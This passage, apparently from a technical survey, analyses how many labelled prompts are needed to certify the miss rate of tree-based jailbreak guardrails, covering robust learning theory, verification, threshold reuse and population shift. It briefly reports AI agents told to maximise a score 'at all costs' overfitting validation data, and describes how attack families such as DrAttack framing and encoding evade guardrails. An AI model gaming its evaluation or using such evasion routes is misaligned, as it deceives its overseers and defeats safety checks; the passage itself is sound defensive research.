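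Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the sets U(x), but the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote. They also constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no algorithm can robustly learn if it must return a member of the class, however many labels it has.

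The construction shows that a class can have low ordinary capacity but high robust capacity. It starts with m examples whose sets of altered versions don't overlap. Each subset of these examples has a classifier that is right everywhere except on one altered version of each example in the subset. The altered versions are chosen so that no two classifiers share a mistake. On any two fixed points, the class can therefore produce at most three of the four labellings, so its VC dimension is 1. But its robust mistakes can form every possible pattern on the m examples, because each subset has a classifier that fails on altered versions of exactly those examples.

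*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) conjectures that most natural classes don't behave like this. Depth-4 trees don't, at least when U(x) is a box of fixed radius. Whether the box reaches a wrong leaf depends only on how each threshold compares with both ends of the box, rather than with a single value, and on the order of the tree's own thresholds. Repeating the earlier count with these changes limits the VC dimension of the robust mistakes to 325, compared with 265 for ordinary mistakes. Bounding the robust error of every tree in the class therefore takes only slightly more labels than bounding the ordinary error.

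For arbitrary classes and sets, the 2019 requirement was sometimes exponential in d. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) reduced it to linear in d for learners that see the altered test batch. In the box example, the error-free case of this result assumes that some classifier in the class withstands changes of twice the radius.

Two 2026 papers removed both conditions. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser trained classifiers on random resamples of the data, fitting each to all the altered versions of its examples, and combined them by majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri used a similar vote and proved that robust learning needs on the order of d/ε labels if some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and d/ε² otherwise. These are the same rates as for ordinary learning.

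The proof leaves out one training example at a time. Each voter trains on a random half of the data. If the vote is wrong on some altered version of the omitted example, at least half of the voters trained without that example get the altered version wrong, while every voter trained with the example gets it right. The voters' mistakes therefore partly reveal which examples each voter trained without. A class of VC dimension d has too few labellings for this to happen with many examples at once, so the vote can fail on at most 60d of them. For d = 265 this limit is 15,900 examples, so the bound guarantees an average robust error of at most 5% with about 318,000 training examples.

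The full vote includes a classifier for every subset of the training data, which is impossible in practice, but a random selection of these classifiers is enough. Montasser showed that the number of voters has to grow with the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers whose verdicts can occur in every combination. This can be exponential in d. For depth-4 trees on 384 features it is at most about 2,600, because a larger set of trees doesn't have enough thresholds to divide the space into a region for every combination.

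### Users who edit their posts to pass a filter

Many people who get round a filter want to change their text as little as possible, unlike determined attackers. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models social media users of this kind. Each user starts with a post x, represented by features, and gains attention by moving it in the direction e of a harmful trend. Publishing z instead of x carries a penalty of c‖z − x‖², where c varies between users. Without a filter, the user would publish x + e/(2c). If the filter blocks that version but would have allowed x, the user moves to the nearest point that the filter accepts, so posts gather just inside the boundary.

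The platform wants a filter that keeps users close to what they originally meant to say, without blocking more than a set share of posts. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a sample of order

(1/ε²) × [H²(p + ln(1/δ)) + v]

is enough to estimate both quantities to within ε for every filter in a class. Here v is the VC dimension of the filters, p is the pseudo-dimension, which plays the same role for numerical outcomes, and H is a limit on the size of those outcomes. For linear filters on ℓ features, v is at most ℓ + 1 and p is of order ℓ², ignoring logarithms. With 384 features, ε = 5% and H = 1, the leading term is about 59 million.

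The result shows that VC theory still applies when people react to the classifier, if their reactions follow a known rule. It doesn't certify a miss rate, because the model has no correct labels and so no errors to count. It also doesn't cover most trees, because it requires the accepted region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted posts stays inside it, and a tree usually accepts several separate boxes. Finding the best filter is NP-hard even among linear ones, and the experiments used artificial data.

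### Checking every allowed change to the features

Formal verification checks whether any allowed change to a particular example can alter the classifier's verdict. For a single tree, this only requires drawing the box of allowed changes around a harmful prompt's embedding and checking whether it overlaps any leaf labelled harmless. A tree of depth 4 has so few leaves that the check is almost instant. If there is no overlap, the tree classifies all of the infinitely many points in the box as harmful.

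Ensembles are harder because the trees' scores add up. An altered example lands in one leaf of each tree, and 250 trees of depth 4 have 16^250, or about 10^301, combinations of leaves. Most combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, such as a feature having to be below 0.02 in one tree and above 0.03 in another. In 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph introduced an exact method based on mixed-integer linear programming. A solver chooses one leaf per tree, keeping the thresholds consistent, to find the smallest change that alters the verdict. The same kind of program can search for the lowest total score within a fixed box. For Reflex-Guard, if that minimum is at least −1.1, the score at the blocking threshold, no allowed change gets the prompt through.

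A quicker check adds up the lowest score that each tree can give within the box. This sum can't exceed the true minimum, so if it is above the threshold, no such change can bring the prompt's score below the threshold. A lower sum is inconclusive, because there may be no single input in the box that reaches the lowest-scoring leaf in every tree.

In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the fastest models to verify were also less robust. Engineers can also train for robustness. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) credits Andriushchenko and Hein with a 2019 method for training boosted trees that are provably robust to bounded changes in every feature.

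Verification also makes held-out testing possible against a limited attacker. A tester can draw 59 harmful prompts at random and verify each one against every allowed change. If all 59 pass, the robust miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, the same bound an ordinary held-out test gives.

However, this certificate applies only if the attacker starts from a random harmful prompt. A robust miss rate of 1% means one harmful prompt in a hundred has a version that gets through. An attacker who chooses the starting prompt can find one of these and keep using the version that gets through, so the repeated-error argument applies again.

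### Why a box of embeddings is not a set of texts

The other difficulty is that attackers change words, while the verifier checks changes to the numbers that the trees receive. Suppose the verifier allows each number in a 384-number embedding to change by up to 0.01. The altered embedding then lies within 0.01 × √384, or about 0.2, of the original. If both embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, where 1 means they are identical. The verification result therefore doesn't cover a rewording with a similarity of 0.9, even if a reader would say that it means the same thing.

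Enlarging the box adds embeddings that no text produces, and perhaps those of harmless texts that the guardrail should pass. The verifier may then report a weakness that no attacker could use, or approve a classifier for blocking harmless texts.

*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Its method generates variants of a sentence by changing characters, words or whole phrases, embeds the sentence and its variants, and encloses the results in a geometric shape. A verifier then checks the classifier everywhere inside the shape. This region is more relevant to language than one defined by an arbitrary radius, but a variant that nobody generated can still fall outside it.

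An operator can avoid the gap if the allowed changes form a finite list of texts. Running the complete guardrail, including the preprocessor and embedding model, on every text in the list shows whether any of them is misclassified. But the list grows quickly. Ten words with five permitted choices each give 9,765,625 versions of one prompt, and the result does not cover changes to an eleventh word or a sixth choice for any of the ten.

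## Whether the test labels helped to choose the classifier

Certifying a 1% miss rate takes 299 labels with a held-out test, but about 31,000 with the tightest class-wide bound for a depth-4 tree. The class-wide bound needs more because it holds even if an engineer uses the labels to choose every split and leaf, whereas a held-out test requires that the labels play no part in choosing the classifier. Many projects fall between these cases because an engineer finishes a model and then uses the test labels to set its threshold or choose between versions. The table shows how many harmful examples each kind of choice requires at 95% confidence.

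| What the labels decide | Harmful examples for a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 299 |
| The threshold, by a rule fixed in advance | 299 |
| Which of seven finished classifiers to use | 492 |
| Any threshold, with the miss rate read off afterwards | 18,445 |
| The whole depth-4 tree | 31,000 |

The figure of 18,445 is for measuring the miss rate to within one percentage point. The other figures assume that the final classifier misses none of the examples.

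### Setting the threshold

Suppose an engineer runs a finished model on n fresh harmful prompts and sets the blocking threshold at the lowest score among them. The labels have now influenced the guardrail, but 299 prompts are still enough to certify with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of harmful prompts. Let s be the score that 1% of all harmful prompts fall below. The miss rate can exceed 1% only if the threshold is above s, which requires all n prompts to score above s. The probability of that is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299.

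The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works whatever their distribution. Samuel Wilks used it in 1941 to set tolerance limits, which cover a stated share of a population with a stated confidence (*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, 2026). Tong, Feng and Li turned it into a rule for any classifier that produces a score, including random forests (*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, 2016). The rule can also allow some misses. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest score requires 473 harmful prompts, and setting it at the eleventh-lowest requires 1,693, the same numbers as for a fixed classifier with one or ten misses.

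A more obvious method is to move the threshold until the observed error rate just meets the limit. Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit, and cross-validation did no better.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise called conformal risk control, which guarantees the error rate only on average over repeated draws of the labelled sample. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among 99 harmful examples holds the average miss rate to 1%. But any one guardrail set up this way has a 37% chance of missing more than 1% of harmful cases, so the method doesn't provide a certificate in the sense used here.

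The lowest-score rule can cause many false alarms, since a single harmful prompt with an unusually low score lowers the threshold. The engineer can measure the false-alarm rate with the same number of harmless examples as an ordinary held-out test, because those examples had no part in setting the threshold.

Lowering the threshold further preserves a guarantee on the miss rate, because it can only reduce misses. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) proves that making a different kind of threshold stricter also preserves its guarantee, even if the choice depends on the calibration data. An operator who lowers Reflex-Guard's threshold for a high-risk use, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest, would therefore keep any certificate for its miss rate, but raising the threshold would void it. For the same reason, an engineer who decides in advance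 to allow at most ten misses in 1,693 can pick any threshold that meets this limit.

The price rises when the engineer looks at the whole curve of misses against false alarms and only then decides which threshold to use and what miss rate to claim. The certificate now has to cover every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does this. In the form that Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit to Pascal Massart, the probability that the observed and true miss rates differ by more than t at any threshold is at most

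2e^(−2nt²).

For t = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives n = 18,445. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual simple bound, gives the same number for a single threshold. Covering all thresholds requires no extra labels because they are nested, meaning that a higher threshold misses everything a lower one does. The number is large because the margin stays one percentage point wide even when the observed miss rate is zero. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) proves a version that tightens near zero, but its constants are not explicit, so it doesn't give a label count.

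Using a fixed grid of thresholds often requires fewer labelled examples. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fixes its candidate thresholds before using the calibration labels, bounds the error of all of them at once, and returns "not certified" if none qualifies.

Thresholds for published guardrails tend to be chosen by accuracy. *AlignTree* (2025) describes a random forest that classifies prompts from a language model's internal activations. Its threshold is the one that maximises an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) on a validation set, which is fine if the certificate is computed from other labels. *GuardNet*, however, ranks detectors by their best F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) over a sweep of thresholds on the same 200 prompts that it reports results for. If half of those prompts are harmful, the inequality gives a margin of about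 14 percentage points on either side of each detector's miss rate.

### Picking the best of several classifiers

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven versions of Reflex-Guard's final classifier. Suppose an engineer tests all seven on the same n harmful prompts and keeps one that misses none. If every version had a true miss rate above 1%, the chance that at least one would miss none is at most 7 × 0.99^n (the union bound), which falls below 5% at n = 492.

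The number of test labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, to 986 for a thousand candidates and 1,673 for a million. If the engineer keeps a depth-4 tree's splits but uses the test labels to reset the verdicts of its 16 leaves, there are 2^16 candidates and the test needs 1,402 labels. The list of candidates must include every version the engineer tried and dropped, and must be complete before any results come in. If the engineer can't meet these conditions, they can choose the winner on separate labels and test it on 299 new ones.

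Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this kind of selection inflates results. They trained 36,000 neural networks on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 random settings at a time. Choosing the settings on the test set instead of a validation set raised the average reported accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points, depending on the network and benchmark, but barely changed the ranking of the networks.

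That is reassuring for comparing models, but a certificate depends on the error rate itself. An inflation of 0.1 percentage points equals a tenth of a 1% limit, and 2.8 points is nearly three times the limit. Random search is also a mild test, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because it chooses each setting without using earlier results.

### When one result shapes the next attempt

Engineers usually look at a result before deciding what to try next. The second classifier then depends on the test labels, so it isn't on any list fixed in advance. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares the number of examples needed with and without adaptivity. For m questions fixed in advance, the number grows with log m. If the analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier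 answers, and those answers are plain averages over the test set, the number can grow in proportion to m.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly reusing a test set can make its accuracy estimates unreliable. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label independent of them, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. An analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, even though the analyst had used that set only to check features one at a time.

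The cost depends on how much information the test gives back. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, at most 2^k different classifiers could have come out of the process, and the union bound covers them all. For a clean test at 1%, the count becomes

n ≈ 299 + 69k.

Each yes-or-no answer therefore requires 69 more labels. Reporting the exact number of misses on 2,568 prompts can reveal up to 11.3 bits, which would require about 780 more labels, so drawing 299 new harmful prompts for the next version would take fewer. A class-wide bound requires no extra labels for feedback, because it holds even for adaptive choices, as Dwork and colleagues note in the 2014 paper. For depth-4 trees, that bound needs 31,000 labels, which is fewer than the per-answer approach needs after roughly 445 bits of feedback.

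Several methods reduce how much testing reveals about the test set. Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper, compares a classifier's accuracy on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment, although the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

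*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scoring method for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit classifiers and see their scores on hidden labels. The method releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Blum and Hardt tested it against an attack in which the entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote. With ordinary scoring, k submissions against n labels can make a worthless classifier look better than chance by an amount of order √(k/n). The Ladder's score stayed close to the true score because random guesses rarely beat the previous best by the required margin.

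The worst-case guarantee is still weak for certification. With 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound requires more than 30,000 labels to keep the best score within ten percentage points of its true value. The method also requires a single score to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the protection can fail when developers see results on many criteria, since a new submission can then be the best in many ways. Their attacks on four language-model benchmarks produced a false winner 95% of the time when task-by-task results were visible for every submission not beaten on all tasks, compared with 49% when only new overall records were visible. Guardrail evaluations that list results by type of attack give similarly detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the problem.

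Withholding full scores during development need not make the final model worse. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In a separate trial, the agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on fresh data.

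### Training on the failures and running the same test again

A common development cycle reveals much more about the test set than a score does. The team collects the test prompts that got past the guardrail, adds them to the training data, retrains and runs the same test again.

The XGBoost version of Reflex-Guard missed about 146 of 2,568 harmful test prompts. If its developers added those 146 to the training data and the new version caught all 2,568, the formula for a clean test would put its miss rate at no more than 0.12%. But a model with 250 trees can easily memorise 146 prompts, so its true miss rate could still be close to the original 5.7%. Leaving the 146 out of the second test wouldn't solve the problem, because the old version had already caught the other 2,422.

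The second run does provide some information if nobody used those 2,422 prompts to build the new version. If the original test set was also an i.i.d. sample, the prompts are a fair sample of the harmful prompts that the old version catches. The new version caught them all, so it misses at most about 0.15% of such prompts, which means retraining caused few new misses among them. The run did not test new prompts of the kind the old version missed, which could make up as much as 6.7% of the harmful population. The new version's miss rate is therefore at most about 6.8%, with 95% confidence overall, compared with the 6.5% bound that the first run had already given for the old version.

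If the cycle continues, the same reasoning applies to each round, and every prompt that any version has missed still counts as a miss. The retrained guardrail may be far better than this bound, but demonstrating that requires new prompts.

The team can reuse the test set with few extra labels if the developers don't learn which prompts the classifier missed. Suppose someone outside the team runs the test and reports only "pass", for no misses, or "fail". After a failure, the developers retrain on attacks they found elsewhere and try again, up to ten times. Each attempt happens only if all the earlier ones failed, so there are at most ten possible classifiers and 528 labels are enough. Under the "better or not" feedback that Bertran and colleagues used, 50 attempts can lead to the seventh improvement in about 14 million ways, so certifying that version at 1% would take about 1,940 labels with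 no misses. Both figures hold only if the test prompts stay out of the training data.

### Public prompts against new ones

When a test set is public, developers may have trained a guardrail on its labels without the evaluator knowing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) looked for signs of this in ten guardrails, all of them language models rather than trees, from companies and research groups including Meta, Google and Alibaba.

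Young ran each guardrail once on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, many of them harmful requests presented as research or corporate security work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports a drop for all ten models, although the published breakdown lists only nine. The margin of error for results on the new set is ±8.2 points.

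Sampling error can't explain a fall of 57 points, but it could explain the smallest fall, which was 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. That difference has a margin of error of about 8.6 points if the prompts are independent.

The public set also included about 500 harmless prompts, compared with 10 in the new set. A guardrail that passes nearly every prompt would therefore score much better on the public set, even if it had never seen any of the prompts. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts let us calculate the results on harmful prompts separately, within a range that depends on how the guardrail handled the 10 new harmless prompts.

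| Guardrail | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B remains almost as large. For Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, the 26-point difference almost disappears, and the model catches roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in each set.

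Even the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B does not prove that its developers trained on the test prompts. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they may be harder. Young also accepts that the guardrails may have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing those particular prompts. *GuardNet* reports an even larger gap for a detector called protectai-v2, with an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts that *GuardNet* describes as unseen. But the 200 prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, while protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, so the two scores may reflect different tasks.

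Separating these explanations would require new prompts collected in the same way as the public ones. Researchers have built matching test sets for image benchmarks. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on a new test set built to match that of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the fall largely to differences between the two sets of images rather than to repeated use of the old test.

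There is less evidence for trees. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that a random forest using only single words as features was competitive with much larger guardrails on test data resembling its training data. Galinkin and Sablotny's forest missed far more jailbreaks in ToxicChat than in data held out from the collection it was trained on. It had not been trained on the held-out prompts, so a large gap between two test sets can arise without leaked labels.

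## Whether red-team prompts represent the traffic the certificate is about

Labelled examples certify a guardrail only on the population they came from, even if nobody used their labels in development. Q is the test population, which supplied the labelled examples, and P is the target population, which the operator wants the certificate to cover. Unless stated otherwise, P and Q contain only harmful prompts, so the error rate is the miss rate.

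Suppose a guardrail catches all of 299 random prompts from Q, so its miss rate on Q is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Two operators install it. The first operator's harmful traffic has the same make-up as Q, while the second operator's consists entirely of prompts that the guardrail misses. If a method uses these test results to bound the miss rate on an operator's harmful traffic, P, and is right for the second operator 95% of the time, it must report a bound of 100% at least 95% of the time. Because both operators have the same test results, it must report 100% just as often for the first. More labels from Q don't help. A useful bound on the miss rate on P requires a linking assumption, a stated limit on how far P may differ from Q.

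Red-team prompts can be easier for a guardrail to catch than ordinary harmful ones, so a test on them does not necessarily err on the safe side. A jailbreak that works well on a language model can still be easy to recognise, for example because it follows a famous template. The random forest that Galinkin and Sablotny favoured did much better on JailbreakHub, whose jailbreaks came from sites such as Reddit and Discord, than on ToxicChat, which comes from real users' conversations with a chatbot.

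### Adding a distance or multiplying by a ratio

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of prompts. The prompts that the guardrail misses are one such set, so

miss rate on P ≤ miss rate on Q + TV(P, Q).

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a looser version for overall error. It adds twice the distance, plus a term for examples that the two populations label differently. That term matters when the people who labelled the test set had a different policy on what counts as harmful.

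To certify a bound of 1% on P when the distance is half a percentage point, the operator needs a bound of 0.5% on Q, which takes 598 clean labels. Real distances are likely to be far larger. Bengali prompts make up 800 of the 2,568 harmful prompts in Reflex-Guard's test set, or 31%. If they make up 1% of an operator's harmful traffic, the distance is at least 30 points. The XGBoost version's bound of 6.5% on Q then becomes about 37% on P, even if nothing else differs.

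An operator can't simply measure the distance either. Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors point out that no method can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary populations. Two samples of long prompts will usually share no prompts, whether they come from the same population or from very different ones.

The additive bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole difference between P and Q consists of prompts that the guardrail misses. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give an example of how pessimistic this can be. They study a filter that checks the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of an email, and aims to let through altered values in at most 2% of cases. When they gradually degraded the detector's scores, a fixed threshold stayed within the 2% limit until the total variation distance reached about 0.41, where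 the bound would have allowed 43%.

The other simple assumption limits a ratio. Suppose no kind of harmful prompt is more than B times as common in P as in Q. The prompts that the guardrail misses are then at most B times as common too, so

miss rate on P ≤ B × miss rate on Q.

With B = 10, keeping the miss rate on P at 1% requires certifying 0.1% on Q, which takes 2,995 labels instead of 299. With B = 100, it takes 29,956 labels.

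"Kind" has to be read very narrowly here, because the limit must hold for whatever set of prompts the guardrail happens to miss. Even if role-play jailbreaks as a whole are at most ten times as common in P as in Q, those in P may use a new template that hardly occurs in Q, and the ratio for that template could be in the thousands.

A ratio of 10 allows a total variation distance of up to 90%, so the multiplicative bound can work where the additive one is useless. But the miss rate must be very low to begin with. Reflex-Guard's miss rate is 6.5%, and multiplying it by ten gives a bound of 65%.

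If Q lacks some kind of prompt that appears in P, no finite ratio B covers it. The operator can assume that such prompts make up at most a share η of P, which bounds the miss rate on P by η + B × the miss rate on Q. With η = 0.5% and B = 10, a 1% certificate takes 5,990 labelled prompts with no misses. The operator cannot check η or B from the red-team set alone, and an attacker who searches for misses will exceed any fixed ratio.

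An operator who knows the actual ratio for each kind of prompt can do better by reweighting the test results. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this helps for systems that must answer at least a set share of queries while keeping errors among the answers below a limit. It proves that if the operator knows only the largest ratio, no valid method can reliably certify every system that meets both requirements by a margin, however many samples it uses. Dividing the inputs in advance into groups that each have a single ratio makes certification possible but difficult. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method that knew the exact ratios issued 583 certificates, and one that had to estimate them issued 8. All of these certificates were correct.

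### How the VC dimension returns

The best-known bound for a change of population replaces total variation with a distance that samples can estimate. It concerns overall error, so P and Q now include harmless prompts as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

error on P ≤ error on Q + D/2 + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

Here m is the number of unlabelled prompts drawn from each population. Any two trees in the class disagree on some fraction of each sample, and D is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of trees. λ is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single tree in the class achieves.

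The proof uses the tree that achieves λ, called h\*, as a stand-in for the correct labels. The finished classifier f can be wrong on P only where h\* is wrong or where f and h\* disagree. Disagreement doesn't depend on labels, so its rate on P can exceed its rate on Q by at most D/2. On Q, f and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

Even if an engineer has already fixed f, the bound still depends on the VC dimension, because h\* is unknown and could be any tree in the class. For depth-4 trees on 384 features, with d = 265 and δ = 5%, the square-root term is 188 percentage points with 26,000 prompts from each population. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 63 million prompts from each. Using the fact that f is fixed roughly halves that number.

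D is often large too. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that estimating D amounts to training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. If some tree in the class correctly classifies 95% of the prompts from each, D is at least 1.8 and adds at least 90 percentage points to the bound. The bound can be large even when D is small, because λ may be large, and nobody can estimate λ without labelled examples from P.

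For the miss rate, λ is zero, because a tree that flags everything misses nothing on either population. But the sample from P must now contain only harmful prompts, and finding them requires labelling. An operator with such a sample can run the guardrail on it and count the misses, without using the bound.

Other assumptions don't remove the need for labels from P. A popular one is covariate shift, under which a given prompt has the same chance of being harmful in both populations, even if it is more common in one. This is reasonable for a guardrail if the same policy defines harm throughout. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift can't guarantee successful learning without labels from P unless the populations are also similar and some classifier in the class does well on both. The paper also shows that reweighting the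 examples from Q to resemble P can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another, even when the available data for the two tasks look the same.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner make much stronger assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect classifier for P. The total number of examples needed, most of which can be unlabelled, still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

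### Only the harmless leaves matter

Many differences between P and Q don't affect a single tree's miss rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that reach leaves labelled harmless, so it is the same on P and Q whenever that share is equal, even if the prompts are spread differently among the leaves.

Suppose a tree has a miss rate of 0.1% on Q. One operator's harmful traffic is 40% like Q and 60% in languages and styles that Q lacks, but all the new prompts land in leaves labelled harmful. The total variation distance from Q is 60%, yet the miss rate falls to 0.04%. Another operator's harmful traffic is 95% like Q and 5% of a new kind that lands in a leaf labelled harmless. The distance is only about 5%, but the miss rate rises to 5.1%, roughly fifty times the rate on Q.

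The operator therefore needs to defend only one claim, for example that harmful prompts reach the harmless leaves at most ten times as often in P as in Q. The same reasoning applies to an ensemble, where the relevant region is the set of inputs that score below the threshold. A depth-4 tree has at most 16 leaves to examine, but a boosted model's region has no such short description.

Interpretable features make the claim easier to assess. If a path to a harmless leaf requires high professionalism and medical relevance, as it might in the clinical detector that Nguyen and colleagues built, a reviewer can try to write harmful prompts with both properties, which isn't possible when the path tests embedding values.

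### The attack family that Reflex-Guard missed

Ahmed and colleagues report a good result on Q that didn't carry over to every other kind of attack. They tested their best version of Reflex-Guard, the HistGradientBoosting model that caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the main test, on three further attack families at the default threshold of 0.25. It caught all 60 prompts with GCG suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking characters found by an optimisation program, and all 100 prompts encoded in Base64. It caught none of the 60 DrAttack prompts, which place a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame such as a research question.

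The main test gave little warning of this. Lowering the threshold changes its recall only slightly, while detection of DrAttack goes from nothing to everything:

| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught | Harmful prompts caught in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 95.9% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 96.5% |
| 0.06 | 33% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 97.6% |
| 0.04 | 75% | 98.1% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 98.7% |

If DrAttack prompts made up 10% of an operator's harmful traffic and the rest resembled the main test, the miss rate at the default threshold would rise from 4.1% to 13.7%. The total variation bound is 14.1%, so it is only slightly pessimistic in this case.

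The team chose the threshold of 0.03 on the same 60 prompts that it catches. The lowest-score rule from the previous section allows a certificate despite this reuse. If the 60 prompts were independent draws from the DrAttack family, the certificate would bound that family's miss rate at 4.9%. It would not cover other families, and the next unfamiliar attack could score below 0.03, just as DrAttack scored below 0.25.

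The published scores also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues report that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, in which case a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, so that threshold would cause no false alarms. Yet the main test's 95.2% precision implies that 5% or 6% of harmless prompts scored at least 0.25. The false-alarm rate at 0.03 is therefore unknown.

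The guardrail's perfect result on Base64 depended on the preprocessor: with decoding switched off, the guardrail caught 7%. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence about other encodings, for which the team describes no decoder.

### Detectors on data sets they had not seen

Detectors from 2024 already performed very differently from one public collection to another. Galinkin and Sablotny tested Meta's PromptGuard detector and two random forests, one using an embedding model from Snowflake and the other using one from NVIDIA. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

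| Detector | Galinkin and Sablotny's own test set | ToxicChat | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, Snowflake embedding | 21.9% / 0.9% | 81.3% / 0.2% | 4.4% / 0.4% |
| Forest, NVIDIA embedding | 23.8% / 0.9% | 29.7% / 4.6% | 0.3% / 14.3% |
| PromptGuard | 12.2% / 19.7% | 18.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 50.7% |

The two forests perform almost identically on their own test set. On ToxicChat, where the published rates imply 91 jailbreaks, the first forest missed 74 and the second missed 27. PromptGuard's false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 51%, so an assumption linking test prompts to real traffic is as necessary for harmless prompts as for harmful ones.

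Another sign that JailbreakHub overlaps with the training data is that the published rates fit a set of 666 jailbreaks, the same number as in one of the three training collections. This could be a coincidence, but public collections overlap heavily. Removing duplicates from the three training collections cut the number of jailbreaks from 2,197 to 1,580.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem more systematically, using 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts, which covered jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and ordinary harmless text. The classifiers were linear probes and small neural networks that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where every data set contributes prompts to both training and testing, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all but one data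 set and tests on the one left out.

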